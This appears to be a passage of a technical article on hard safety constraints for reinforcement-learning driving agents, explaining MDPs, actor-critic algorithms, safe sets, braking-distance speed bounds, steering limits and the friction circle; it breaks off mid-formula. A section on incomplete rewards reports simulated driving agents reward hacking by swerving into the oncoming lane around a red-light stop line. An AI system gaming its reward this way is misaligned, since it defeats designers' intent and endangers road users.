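# Hard safety constraints for reinforcement learning agents that drive cars

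## How a driving agent learns, and what it means to constrain it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by acting and receiving a numerical score, the reward, for the results. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers a decade of fast-growing work that applies reinforcement learning to driving tasks, from keeping to a lane to crossing a city. The agent learns by trying actions, and on a road some of those actions can cause crashes. A hard safety constraint is a condition, such as not exceeding a maximum safe speed, that must hold at every moment, in training as well as in use, however little the agent has learned.

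### One step of learning

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment on a real car that shows the whole learning cycle. A deep reinforcement learning agent controlled a two-seat electric Renault Twizy on 250 metres of private road. At each step the network received an observation consisting of one image from a forward-facing camera and the car's speed and steering angle. It returned an action of two numbers, a steering command between −1 and 1 and a target speed in km/h. The car moved, and the network received a new observation and a reward equal to the forward speed. When the car strayed, a safety driver took over and the episode ended, so a network that stayed in lane for longer collected more reward. While the driver brought the car back to the middle of the road, the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds making 250 small corrections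 to the network, each based on a batch of 64 remembered steps.

During training, the software also added random noise to the network's actions so that the car would try alternatives to the network's current best guess and the network could learn from the results. With random actions alone, the car drove about 7 metres between takeovers. The best version, which compressed the camera image before learning from it, drove the full route without a takeover after 11 episodes and 15 minutes of driving.

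The Twizy drove slowly on an easy road (an episode ended if it passed 10 km/h), and the field has since moved on to large-scale training in simulated cities. But nothing in the learning algorithm kept the car on the road, so it relied on a person to brake before it went into the ditch.

The driving task is modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. T, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each possible next state. In traffic, a state often holds the position, velocity and heading of every nearby vehicle, as in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Li and colleagues report that most studies train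 only one car and treat all other road users as part of its environment, which means T includes how every other driver reacts. Nobody can write that function down accurately, so most driving agents are "model-free", meaning they learn from sampled steps and never represent T.

A policy, written π, is the learned function from what the car observes to an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

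Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount matters for safety because a mistake whose consequences arrive late barely changes the return. Kendall and colleagues used γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its full value, and a reward fifty steps ahead counts for about 0.5%.

### Actor and critic

Many of the best-known game-playing agents learn a value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. They then pick the action with the highest value. The standard network for this, the deep Q-network, has one output per action, so it fails on continuous control, where the number of possible actions is infinite (*Reward Machines*, 2020). One can divide each control's range into a few settings, but the number of actions then grows exponentially with the number of controls. *Continuous control with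 deep reinforcement learning* (2015) gives the example of a system with seven degrees of freedom, like the human arm, where even three settings per joint make 3⁷ = 2,187 actions.

The argument that a finite list of actions would need too many combinations is weaker for a car than textbooks suggest. With 21 settings each for steering and speed, there are 441 combinations, which is manageable, and some current driving research does use a finite list. A better reason to use continuous actions is that they can give a smoother ride. Kendall and colleagues found that discrete actions produced a jerky policy in their simulator.

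The usual answer for a continuous action space is a pair of networks. The actor, μ, takes the state and outputs the action itself. The critic estimates Q for that action. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate Q(s, a) with the target

y = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′))

and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference. Then it adjusts the actor in whichever direction makes the critic's estimate rise. Four algorithms of this family recur in the driving literature:

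- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is the scheme just described, with one definite action per state and noise added from outside for exploration.
- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) trains two critics, trusts the lower estimate, and updates the actor less often.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) outputs a bell curve over actions instead of a single action, and pays the agent a bonus for staying random.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns from freshly collected driving and limits how far one update can move the policy.

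According to Li and colleagues, PPO and SAC now dominate research on driving. None of the four algorithms keeps a car safe by itself. The critic learns that an action is dangerous from steps in which something bad followed it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), lists the built-in guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

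### What the agent controls, and what a limit on it controls

Designers can give the network control at different levels. At the lowest level, it outputs steering and pedal commands. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers studies in the open simulator CARLA, finds that networks most commonly control steering and speed together. Steering is typically a number between −1 and 1, and speed is controlled either by a throttle value between 0 and 1 or by a single signed number, with negative values for braking.

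To see what a limit on these numbers achieves one needs a model of how a car responds. The simplest in wide use is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, move every vehicle in their motorway simulator by it:

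| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ẋ = v cos(ψ + β) | rate of change of position along the x axis |
| ẏ = v sin(ψ + β) | rate of change of position along the y axis |
| ψ̇ = (v / l_r) sin β | rate at which the heading turns |
| v̇ = a / cos β | rate of change of speed |
| β = arctan( l_r tan δ / (l_f + l_r) ) | angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel |

The state is the position (x, y), the heading ψ and the speed v. The inputs are the steering angle δ of the front wheel and the acceleration a. The distances from the car's centre of mass to the front and rear axles are l_f and l_r.

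If a car has both lengths at 1.4 metres and its steering is capped at 5 degrees, the model gives a tightest turn with a radius of about 32 metres at any speed. At 5 m/s, the sideways acceleration in that turn is 0.8 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. At 30 m/s, the turn would require 28 m/s², nearly three times the pull of gravity, and an ordinary tyre would lose its grip long before that. The model doesn't show this loss of grip because it leaves out tyre slip. A fixed limit on steering angle therefore limits how tightly the car can turn, but not the sideways force. Similarly, a limit on acceleration doesn't limit speed, since a car held to 1 m/s² can still reach motorway speed in half a minute.

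One level up, the network outputs a target speed and a position across the road, and conventional controllers operate the pedals and steering wheel to reach them. De Cooman and colleagues let their agent act this way. A limit at this level can match a traffic rule directly, for instance no more than 20 m/s, but it applies to the requested speed, which the car takes time to reach. If a car is doing 30 m/s when the limit drops to 20 m/s, and it brakes at 5 m/s², it stays above the limit for two seconds and covers 50 metres. The limit therefore has to allow for this lag and for any overshoot by the controllers.

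At the highest of the three levels, the network proposes a whole trajectory, or a few parameters from which a planner builds one. This output is the easiest to inspect, because a checker can compare each point of the plan with the road edge and the predicted positions of other cars before the car follows it. But the check stops at the plan's last point, so a plan can satisfy every constraint and still end at high speed just short of an obstacle beyond the planning horizon. Derajić (2026) uses this case to motivate much of his dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. The check also does not cover the difference between the planned path and the one the car actually drives.

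### Soft, probabilistic and hard

A rule such as "the car keeps its distance" can be enforced with different degrees of strictness. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes a constraint as a function c that must not exceed zero. For a following distance, c could be the required gap minus the actual gap. A hard guarantee means that c ≤ 0 at every step. A probabilistic guarantee means that c ≤ 0 with at least some probability p at each step. A soft constraint only encourages c ≤ 0, either by penalizing violations or by limiting the expected total of c over a journey, as constrained Markov decision processes do.

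A constraint that must hold with probability p at each step can be weaker than it looks. If p = 0.999, a controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour and could average 36 violations in that hour while still meeting the constraint. A limit on expected cost restricts any particular moment even less, because long stretches of faultless driving can offset a bad one.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the research into the same three grades and describes what each requires. Soft methods need no model of the car or the traffic, and they let the agent take any action while it learns. Probabilistic methods need a probabilistic model and sometimes miss an unsafe action. Hard guarantees are deduced from assumptions, which can be false. They need a model that covers everything relevant that the real system can do, and hard methods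 do not apply without one. Even with such a model, designers often weaken the specification to "legal safety", under which a collision that another road user makes inevitable does not count against the car.

### The car that can no longer stop

A car can be in an unsafe state before it touches anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid a crash.

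A car heading straight for a wall at speed v, with maximum braking b, needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s², that is 25 metres. If the wall is 26 metres away, the car is in a safe state, meaning it can take some sequence of actions that avoids a collision for all future time. At 24 metres it is no longer in a safe state, although a passer-by would see no difference.

Safe actions follow from safe states. An action belongs to the safe action set of a state if the car is still in a safe state after taking it. Suppose that the controller in this example decides every tenth of a second:

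| Distance to the wall at 20 m/s | Safe action set |
|---|---|
| 40 m | anything from full braking to brisk acceleration |
| 26 m | braking at between about 4 and 8 m/s² |
| 25 m | full braking only |
| 24 m | empty |

At 26 metres, coasting for a tenth of a second uses up 2 metres and leaves the car unable to stop in time. Coasting is therefore unsafe there, but it causes no crash for more than two seconds, so a filter that checks only for imminent contact would allow it.

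The scheme depends on control invariance. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one permitted action keeps the car inside the set. If the set contains no collisions and the car starts inside it, the guarantee follows by induction, because at every step some permitted action keeps the car inside. Unlike walls, other drivers can move, so when they are involved the action must work against everything they might do within an assumed limit, called the disturbance bound.

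Derajić calls the largest control invariant set without collisions the maximal safe set. Computing it exactly is practical only for small problems, because standard solvers use a grid over the state space and the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. The limit is usually five or six variables, and the bicycle model needs four for one car. Practical methods for traffic therefore use a smaller set that they can verify. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the check may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. A method's conservatism is the driving performance it loses by rejecting safe actions.

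### Fixed limits and limits that move

A fixed limit on a network's output is a hard constraint that is easy to impose. If the last operation in the network is the function tanh, whose value always lies between −1 and 1, then a target speed of 15 × (1 + tanh z) m/s lies between 0 and 30 m/s for every possible internal value z, whether or not the network has been trained. Clipping the output to this range also enforces the limit. Engineers routinely use these methods to keep commands within the physical limits of motors and steering racks.

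But such a limit is the same in every state. In the wall example, the only fixed limit on acceleration that is safe at 25 metres is permanent full braking, which would keep the car parked. Any limit loose enough for ordinary driving would allow the crash.

A useful limit must change with the traffic, and the network's last layer cannot make it do so alone. One component must recalculate the limit at each step, using the positions and speeds of everything relevant and a model of what those things may do next. Another must keep the action within the limit, either by narrowing the policy's choice beforehand or by correcting the action afterwards. The designer must also show that the permitted range will never be empty. During learning, ordinary exploration noise added after the last layer can push an action back outside the limit, so De Cooman and colleagues draw the noise from a bell curve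 with the tails cut off. If a filter changes the action after the policy has chosen it, the critic's training must account for which of the two actions earned the reward.

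## Why methods that win games do not carry over directly to the road

Deep reinforcement learning became famous through games. In 2015 the deep Q-network, whose only inputs were the screen and the score, played 49 Atari games at a level comparable to a professional games tester. In 2017 AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go through self-play, using copies of itself as opponents. Neither system had or needed any safety constraint beyond the rules of the game. Driving differs from these games in how much harm a mistake can do, how exactly a computer can reproduce the task, what form the actions take, how fully the score reflects the goal, and how often decisive events occur.

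### The cost of a mistake

When an Atari agent loses its last life, the game restarts with no harm done beyond the computer time used. The agent needs these losses to learn, so an agent trained the same way on a road would need to crash.

In the Twizy experiment, the safety driver took over when the car would otherwise have crashed. The network that learned the route in 11 episodes drove only 195.5 metres in training, an average of about 18 metres per episode and less in total than the length of the road. Kendall and colleagues also trained a network on uncompressed camera images, which took 35 episodes and 299 metres. That network still needed one takeover in its test.

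The driver's presence limited what the agent could learn. The team had to keep the exploration noise mild enough for the driver to anticipate, although stronger noise would have covered more situations. When somebody else wanted to use the road, the team could stop the episode and restore the network to its earlier state, so the agent learned nothing from meeting traffic. Relying on the driver to intervene also required low speed. A car travelling below 10 km/h takes more than six seconds to cover 18 metres, but at 30 m/s it takes 0.6 seconds, which is less time than most people need to get a foot onto the brake.

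Simulated crashes, like crashes in a game, do no harm, which is why almost all large-scale training now happens in simulation. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021), a simulated car that was learning to follow another vehicle collided 30 times during 5,000 training episodes. With "safety cages", which are rule-based limits on its actions, it had no collisions in training.

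### Exact rules and approximate simulators

The rules of chess determine which position follows each move. AlphaZero's developers gave it those rules, and it used them to search through possible continuations before each move. The deep Q-network wasn't given the rules of its games, but its developers tested it on the same games it had trained on, so whatever it had learned about a game was still true in the test.

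A road simulator only approximates the road, and even a single car's response is hard to model accurately. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run them on a real vehicle. Their early agents took sharp bends at speeds impossible for a real car, until the team limited tyre friction in the simulator. When the team tested its policies in another simulator, CARLA, the policies at first made no meaningful progress because they steered too much or too little. The team fixed this by multiplying every steering and acceleration command during training by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which was not included in the network's input.

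A trained policy became useless when it was moved between two pieces of software in which the car responded differently to its controls. The difference between software and a real car, with worn tyres and a wet road, is likely to be larger.

### Lists of moves and ranges of numbers

A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves. The software lists them and gives every other move a probability of zero, so even an untrained network cannot play an illegal move. This hard constraint takes almost no computation to enforce.

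Checking whether a move is legal takes little computation, partly because legality depends only on the present position and a few facts about earlier moves. The software doesn't have to work out whether a move loses the game, and AlphaZero was free to play losing moves. An unsafe driving action is more like a losing move than an illegal one. In the example of the car 26 metres from a wall, coasting breaks no rule, so the software can remove it from the list of allowed actions only by predicting what happens next.

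The other reason is that a game's list of moves is finite. Some driving agents also choose from a finite list. The Tartu policies had 7 accelerations and 13 steering angles, or 91 combinations. With a reliable safety test, a computer could check all 91 and remove the unsafe ones.

A steering command can take any value between two limits, so it is impossible to check every value, and testing only a sample leaves gaps. For a car 1.8 metres wide with 2.8 metres between its axles, the bicycle model predicts that steering straight ahead and steering one degree to the left lead to paths about 2.8 metres apart after 30 metres. This leaves a gap of about a metre between the two strips of road the car would cover. If a pedestrian is standing in that gap, both tested actions are safe, but steering half a degree to the left would hit the pedestrian.

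A method for continuous actions must approve or reject whole ranges at once. This is easy for braking in front of a wall, because braking harder is always at least as safe, so the method only has to find the weakest braking that stops the car in time. Steering is harder because a car can sometimes pass an obstacle on either the left or the right. The safe steering angles then form two separate ranges, and averaging a safe angle from each can cause a collision.

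### An incomplete score

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that in chess, a reward of +1 for a win is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Drivers have separate destinations but a common interest in not colliding, and they coordinate through conventions. An agent rewarded only for reaching a destination safely may drive there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

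Designers respond by adding terms to the reward, and every term is an approximation that the agent can exploit. Sisask and colleagues penalised their agents for crossing a stop line while the light was red. The line in their simulator spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the agents sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. This is reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing what the designer wanted. The team inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% of them to this behaviour. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators use different definitions of running a red light.

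Discounting future rewards can make a driving agent "impatient". If a red light lasts long enough, the agent can gain by taking the penalty and driving through. For this reason, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, never let a red light last longer than ten seconds when training agents in the Gigaflow simulator.

A hard constraint would solve the problem of impatience, because the agent could not violate it for any amount of reward. But it would not have helped in Tartu, because a rule against crossing the line on red still permits the detour through the oncoming lane, however strictly a filter enforces it. Hard constraints work best for conditions that a designer can write down completely, such as a speed or a distance.

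### Rare events

Every chess game ends in a result after dozens of moves, so each one teaches the agent something about winning. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km for each crash that police record, according to figures that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite. An agent driving at 50 km/h and making ten decisions a second would make roughly 600 million decisions over that distance.

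Kendall and colleagues expected this to limit their method, because takeovers become less frequent as the agent improves, which weakens the training signal. The same problem arises in Gigaflow, where most steps show a car driving straight in orderly traffic and the critic already predicts the return almost perfectly. The training program therefore discards the steps in which the action turned out hardly better or worse than the critic had predicted, about 80% of the total. This more than doubled the speed of training.

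Designers can also add hazards to a simulation, but only the kinds they have thought of. In Gigaflow, up to 10% of the cars brake hard at random moments, and up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes how the truck developer trains in simulation to prepare for dangerous combinations of events that a driver may not meet in years.

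### Gran Turismo Sophy

Penalties alone have nonetheless produced excellent driving. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Ten times a second, it chooses two real numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle and brake combined. Its reward increased when it made progress along the track or overtook another car, and decreased when it left the track, hit a wall, skidded or touched another car.

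GT Sophy trained on 10 to 20 consoles, each running up to 20 cars. It could get around a track within a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the reference data. It needed another nine days or more, for a total of over 45,000 hours of driving, to gain the last tenths of a second. In July 2021 it beat three of the world's top players in time trials by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. That month, four copies of it lost a team race to four leading Japanese players, 86 points to 70, but they won the rematch in October, 104 to 52.

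GT Sophy, which was trained with penalties, is a serious counterexample to the idea that continuous control near human drivers requires hard limits. But the penalties did not prevent all violations. In a test by Wurman and colleagues on one circuit, 98% of laps stayed within bounds with the off-track penalty and 90% without it. In the last race of the October match, the stewards penalised GT Sophy twice for excessive contact. On a racetrack, a few such incidents are acceptable if the agent still wins.

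Human drivers sometimes brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent trained only by self-play, racing against copies of itself, has not learned to allow for this and runs into the car in front. Wurman and colleagues therefore added older versions of the agent and the game's slower built-in drivers as opponents. They also tried to penalise the agent only for collisions that were its fault, but racing rules leave fault to the judgement of stewards, and the agent seemed more aggressive to stewards and test drivers as the team modelled blame more precisely. The team eventually penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for the worst kinds.

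Rare situations also needed dedicated practice. To overtake by slipstreaming, a car must be close behind another on a long straight, which may never happen during a race. The team took advice from a retired competitive player and built practice scenarios around such moments.

GT Sophy dealt with real-valued actions, vague rules and rare events. But a crash in Gran Turismo injures nobody, and the agent raced in the same game in which it had trained, so it did not have to transfer what it learned from a simulator to the real world.

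### Self-play on simulated roads

Gigaflow uses self-play to train agents for ordinary traffic, without any recorded human driving. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same network. The rewards and penalties are weighted randomly for each agent, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights.

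Gigaflow uses discrete actions and hard limits, so it does not prove that continuous driving can do without such limits, as is sometimes thought. At each step the policy picks one of 12 commands, each of which combines one of four rates of change for forward acceleration with one of three for sideways acceleration. The simulator then caps braking at 5 m/s², sideways acceleration at 4 m/s², and top speed at a value between about 13 and 30 m/s that it draws for each vehicle. These limits are fixed, and only the reward discourages collisions.

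The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks without training on them. In a long simulated test, it averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). That is over three times the distance between police-recorded crashes for human drivers in the United States. But the test conditions favoured the policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, let the agents act more often, and set every agent, each a copy of the policy, to put safety first.

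An incident rate depends heavily on how the other cars behave, as the same policy's results in Waymax show. In this benchmark, built from recorded traffic, simulated cars follow the paths of real drivers, and the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined them all and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed the rest to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so together they cover less than 4,410 km, which means at least one avoidable at-fault collision per 900 km. Some of the five had other contributing causes, and the scenes include many merges and difficult turns, so this figure is not an estimate for everyday driving.

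Training in simulation harms no one. Early in a Gigaflow run, the agents veer out of their lanes and crash, and many of the harder skills become reliable only after 90 million km or more, so this kind of training could not be allowed on public roads.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real vehicles. Their agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, whereas a real car has to infer them from cameras and other sensors. *TerraZero* (2026) also faults Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps and uniform vehicle dynamics. The second criticism is a little harsh because, although all vehicles follow the same bicycle model, the simulator varies their size, top speed and response to the controls.

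Work on the sensor problem has moved quickly. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by self-play on simple rendered images of boxes and lines, then adapted only its vision component to real camera images. The policy achieved the best score on HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, without imitating human driving, but it completed only about 50% of each route on average.

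### Driving among people

Two copies of a policy can settle on a convention that human drivers do not share. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road had to give way to one on a main road. A copy of the policy drove each car, and no two cars collided. But in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way, although a human driver in that position would expect the other car to wait. When the team hid the stop lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one case, so there was no sign that the policy used the lines.

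The Tartu policies scored about 30 out of 100 on the main CARLA benchmark, against 93 for Gigaflow, and their collision rates are too high for real roads, according to Sisask and colleagues. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the better of the two at avoiding collisions trained on only 57 years of driving, so the gap is weak evidence about what larger runs could do.

Cornelisse and colleagues measured the harm from private conventions more directly. They trained agents by self-play, with only a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. For some agents, they also trained a network to imitate a small amount of human driving and penalised the agent for departing from that network's choices. They tested the agents on 10,000 new nine-second scenes, first among copies of themselves and then among replayed recordings of human drivers.

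| Training | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among recorded humans | Off the road among recorded humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| With 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| With 3 hours of human driving | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the agents left the road more often. They still caused collisions in 0.6% of nine-second scenes, which is about one every 25 minutes of driving. The test replays recorded drivers, who can't react to the agent. Real drivers can help avoid a collision, but a car can't count on them to do so.

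Sisask and colleagues suggest closing the remaining gap through more training with larger networks and by teaching the traffic code explicitly with extra rewards or human examples. These methods change what the policy is likely to do, but they don't check the chosen action against the surrounding traffic before the car carries it out.

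## Computing speed limits and turning bounds from the traffic situation

Software can compute a limit that changes with the traffic by doing a short calculation on measured distances and speeds, even before a network has learned anything. For speed, the calculation starts from the worst case normally expected of a leading car, which is braking as hard as it can.

### From braking distance to a speed bound

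De Cooman and colleagues use a braking criterion for two vehicles on the same path. The leader drives at speed v_L and the follower at v_F, the gap between them is Δx, and both can brake at a rate b. A leader that brakes to a standstill travels another v_L²/(2b) metres. A follower that starts braking at the same instant travels v_F²/(2b). When both have stopped, the remaining gap is

Δx + v_L²/(2b) − v_F²/(2b)

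and it must be larger than a chosen minimum, d. The present gap Δx must be larger than d as well. This extra condition only matters when the follower is the slower car, since the gap then widens during the stop and is smallest at the start.

Setting the remaining gap equal to d and solving for v_F gives the follower's highest safe speed:

v_max = √( v_L² + 2b (Δx − d) )

Suppose the leader is 30 metres ahead and travelling at 20 m/s, the minimum gap is 5 metres, and both cars can brake at 6 m/s². Then v_max = √(400 + 2 × 6 × 25) = √700, or about 26.5 m/s. At that speed the follower needs 58.3 metres to stop and the leader needs 33.3, so the gap shrinks by 25 metres and the follower stops 5 metres behind the leader. The simulated motorway of De Cooman and colleagues has a speed limit of 30 m/s, so the traffic sets the lower limit here. If the leader were travelling at 25 m/s, the formula would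 give 30.4 m/s and the road's limit would apply instead. If the leader were stationary, the formula would give 17.3 m/s.

The formula would be of little use if the bound could drop faster than a car can slow down. Differentiating v_max² while the leader brakes at b gives

2 v_max v̇_max = −2b v_L + 2b (v_L − v_F) = −2b v_F

When a follower drives exactly at the bound, v_F = v_max, so v̇_max = −b. Even in an emergency stop, the bound therefore falls at a rate of only b, and a follower that brakes at b stays exactly at the bound.

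That holds only while the leader is the same car. If another car doing 20 m/s cuts in 12 metres ahead, the bound drops at once from 26.5 to 22 m/s, and no car can brake that quickly. This need not cause a crash, because the follower can match the newcomer's speed before the gap shrinks by more than about 3.5 metres. But until the follower has slowed enough, its safety depends on the newcomer not braking hard.

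When several vehicles are ahead, De Cooman and colleagues compute the speed bound for each one whose path overlaps the car's own, and use the lowest. They include only vehicles in the agent's observation. On a real road, the sensors' range therefore also limits the car's speed, because a stationary car could be just beyond it. With the same braking and minimum gap, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs a sensor range of at least 80 metres.

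### Room to change lanes

A car that changes lanes gets a new leader and a new follower, so the criterion applies to both. At each lateral position, the software checks every visible vehicle that the car would overlap there, treating the car as the follower of vehicles ahead and the leader of vehicles behind. A safe lateral interval is an unbroken range of positions that all pass. De Cooman and colleagues take the interval nearest to the car's current position and make it as wide as possible. A car inside the interval can move to any other position in it without crossing one that fails.

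Suppose a car is doing 25 m/s in the middle of three lanes, again with braking of 6 m/s² and a minimum gap of 5 metres. In the right-hand lane, a lorry 25 metres ahead is doing 18 m/s. If the car moved in behind it and the lorry then made an emergency stop, the remaining gap would be 25 + (324 − 625)/12, which is just below zero, so the right-hand lane is closed. In the left-hand lane, a car 20 metres behind is doing 28 m/s. The remaining gap would be 20 + (625 − 784)/12, or 6.75 metres, so the left-hand lane is open. If that car were doing 30 m/s, the gap would be −2.9 metres and the left-hand lane would be closed too.

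Suppose lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the car is 1.8 metres wide and the lorry is 2.5 metres wide, with each vehicle driving in the centre of its lane. If the left-hand lane is open, the middle of the car may lie anywhere from 1.35 metres right of its lane's centre to 4.35 metres left of it. At the right-hand limit, the car would pass the lorry with no clearance, so a usable constraint needs a sideways margin. It also needs a separate rule if the car is to stay between its lane markings.

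The calculation is also generous about the driver behind, whom it credits with braking at the very instant the car in front does. Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, allow for this driver's reaction time. Their controller forbids a lane change unless the gap behind is at least

v_F r_F + v_F²/(2b_F) − v_E²/(2b_E) + ε

where r_F is the reaction time of the driver behind, v_E is the speed of the car changing lanes, b_F and b_E are the two braking rates, and ε is the gap that must remain after both have stopped. For the driver approaching at 28 m/s, the instant-reaction version requires 18 metres. A reaction time of one second raises that to 46 metres, and the lane change that looked safe at 20 metres is no longer permissible.

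### How tightly the car may turn

A car that follows a curve of radius R at speed v accelerates sideways at v²/R. If a designer limits this acceleration to a_y, the tightest permissible curve has radius v²/a_y. In the bicycle model, a car whose axles are L metres apart follows a curve of radius R when its front wheels point about arctan(L/R) away from straight ahead. Together these give a steering bound that depends on speed:

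δ_max = arctan( L a_y / v² )

For a limit of 3 m/s² and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, the bound works out as follows.

| Speed | Minimum radius | Maximum steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 8 m | 18.6° |
| 10 m/s | 33 m | 4.8° |
| 20 m/s | 133 m | 1.2° |
| 30 m/s | 300 m | 0.5° |

The fixed 5-degree cap is therefore about ten times too high at 30 m/s. A fixed half-degree cap is safe at every speed in the table, but it would prevent the car from turning at a street corner.

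Solving the same relation for speed gives the limit for a bend, v = √(a_y R). A bend with a radius of 100 metres allows 17.3 m/s. The car must be down to that speed when it arrives, so at a distance s before the bend its speed can be at most √(a_y R + 2bs). This is the formula for following a leader, with the bend's speed limit in place of the leader's speed. With gentle braking of b = 3 m/s², a car 50 metres before this bend can be travelling at up to 24.5 m/s.

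The steering also needs a bound on how far it may move in one step, because a bound on the angle doesn't limit how suddenly the angle changes. At 30 m/s, a network could turn the wheels from straight ahead to half a degree within a tenth of a second and stay inside the angle bound. The sideways acceleration would jump from 0 to 3 m/s² in that time, which is a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of 30 m/s³. Limiting the jerk to 5 m/s³ would spread the same movement over 0.6 seconds.

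### One supply of grip

So far braking and turning have had separate limits, but the same four patches of rubber do both. A tyre can push against the road with only so much force, whatever the direction. If G is the largest acceleration that the tyres can produce, the braking a_x and the sideways acceleration a_y must satisfy

√( a_x² + a_y² ) ≤ G

On a graph with braking along one axis and turning along the other, the possible combinations fill a circle of radius G, known as the friction circle. For real tyres, the shape is closer to an ellipse, and its size depends on the tyre, the load and the road surface.

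On a dry road G might be 8 m/s². A car turning at 3 m/s² can then still brake at 7.4 m/s². At 5 m/s² of turning, 6.2 m/s² remains for braking, and at 7 m/s² only 3.9 m/s² remains, less than half of what the car could do in a straight line. Capping turning at 3 m/s² is therefore a worthwhile precaution, because it keeps over 90% of the braking available for an emergency.

A network that outputs steering and braking as two numbers, each with its own range, can command a combination outside the circle, because two independent ranges form a rectangle whose corner can extend past it. With limits of 6 m/s² on both braking and turning, each command seems acceptable alone, but using both in full requires 8.5 m/s² and the car slides. The designer can shrink the rectangle until it fits inside the circle, which leaves some grip unused, or make the limit on one control depend on the other. The braking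 rate of 6 m/s² in the car-following example stays inside the circle when combined with 3 m/s² of turning, since the two together require 6.7 m/s².

### Reaction time and unequal brakes

The braking criterion is weak when both cars drive at the same speed. The two stopping distances cancel, so the criterion only requires the gap to exceed d. With a 5-metre minimum, a car may follow another at 30 m/s from just over 5 metres away, a distance it covers in a sixth of a second. De Cooman and colleagues state the two assumptions behind this, both of which can hold in a simulator: followers react without delay, and every vehicle has the same maximum braking.

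A common alternative is a threshold on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. This is no better here, because at equal speeds the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite at any distance. Shi and colleagues reject such thresholds because they are arbitrary and give no guarantee in the worst case.

The best-known formula without these two assumptions comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to express mathematically the legal duty to drive with reasonable care. They wanted rules that an engineer can prove a car obeys, because they thought it was hopeless to prove safety by test driving. Their target was one death per billion hours, a thousand times better than human drivers.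 Demonstrating that statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every change to the planning software.

In RSS, the smallest safe distance between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

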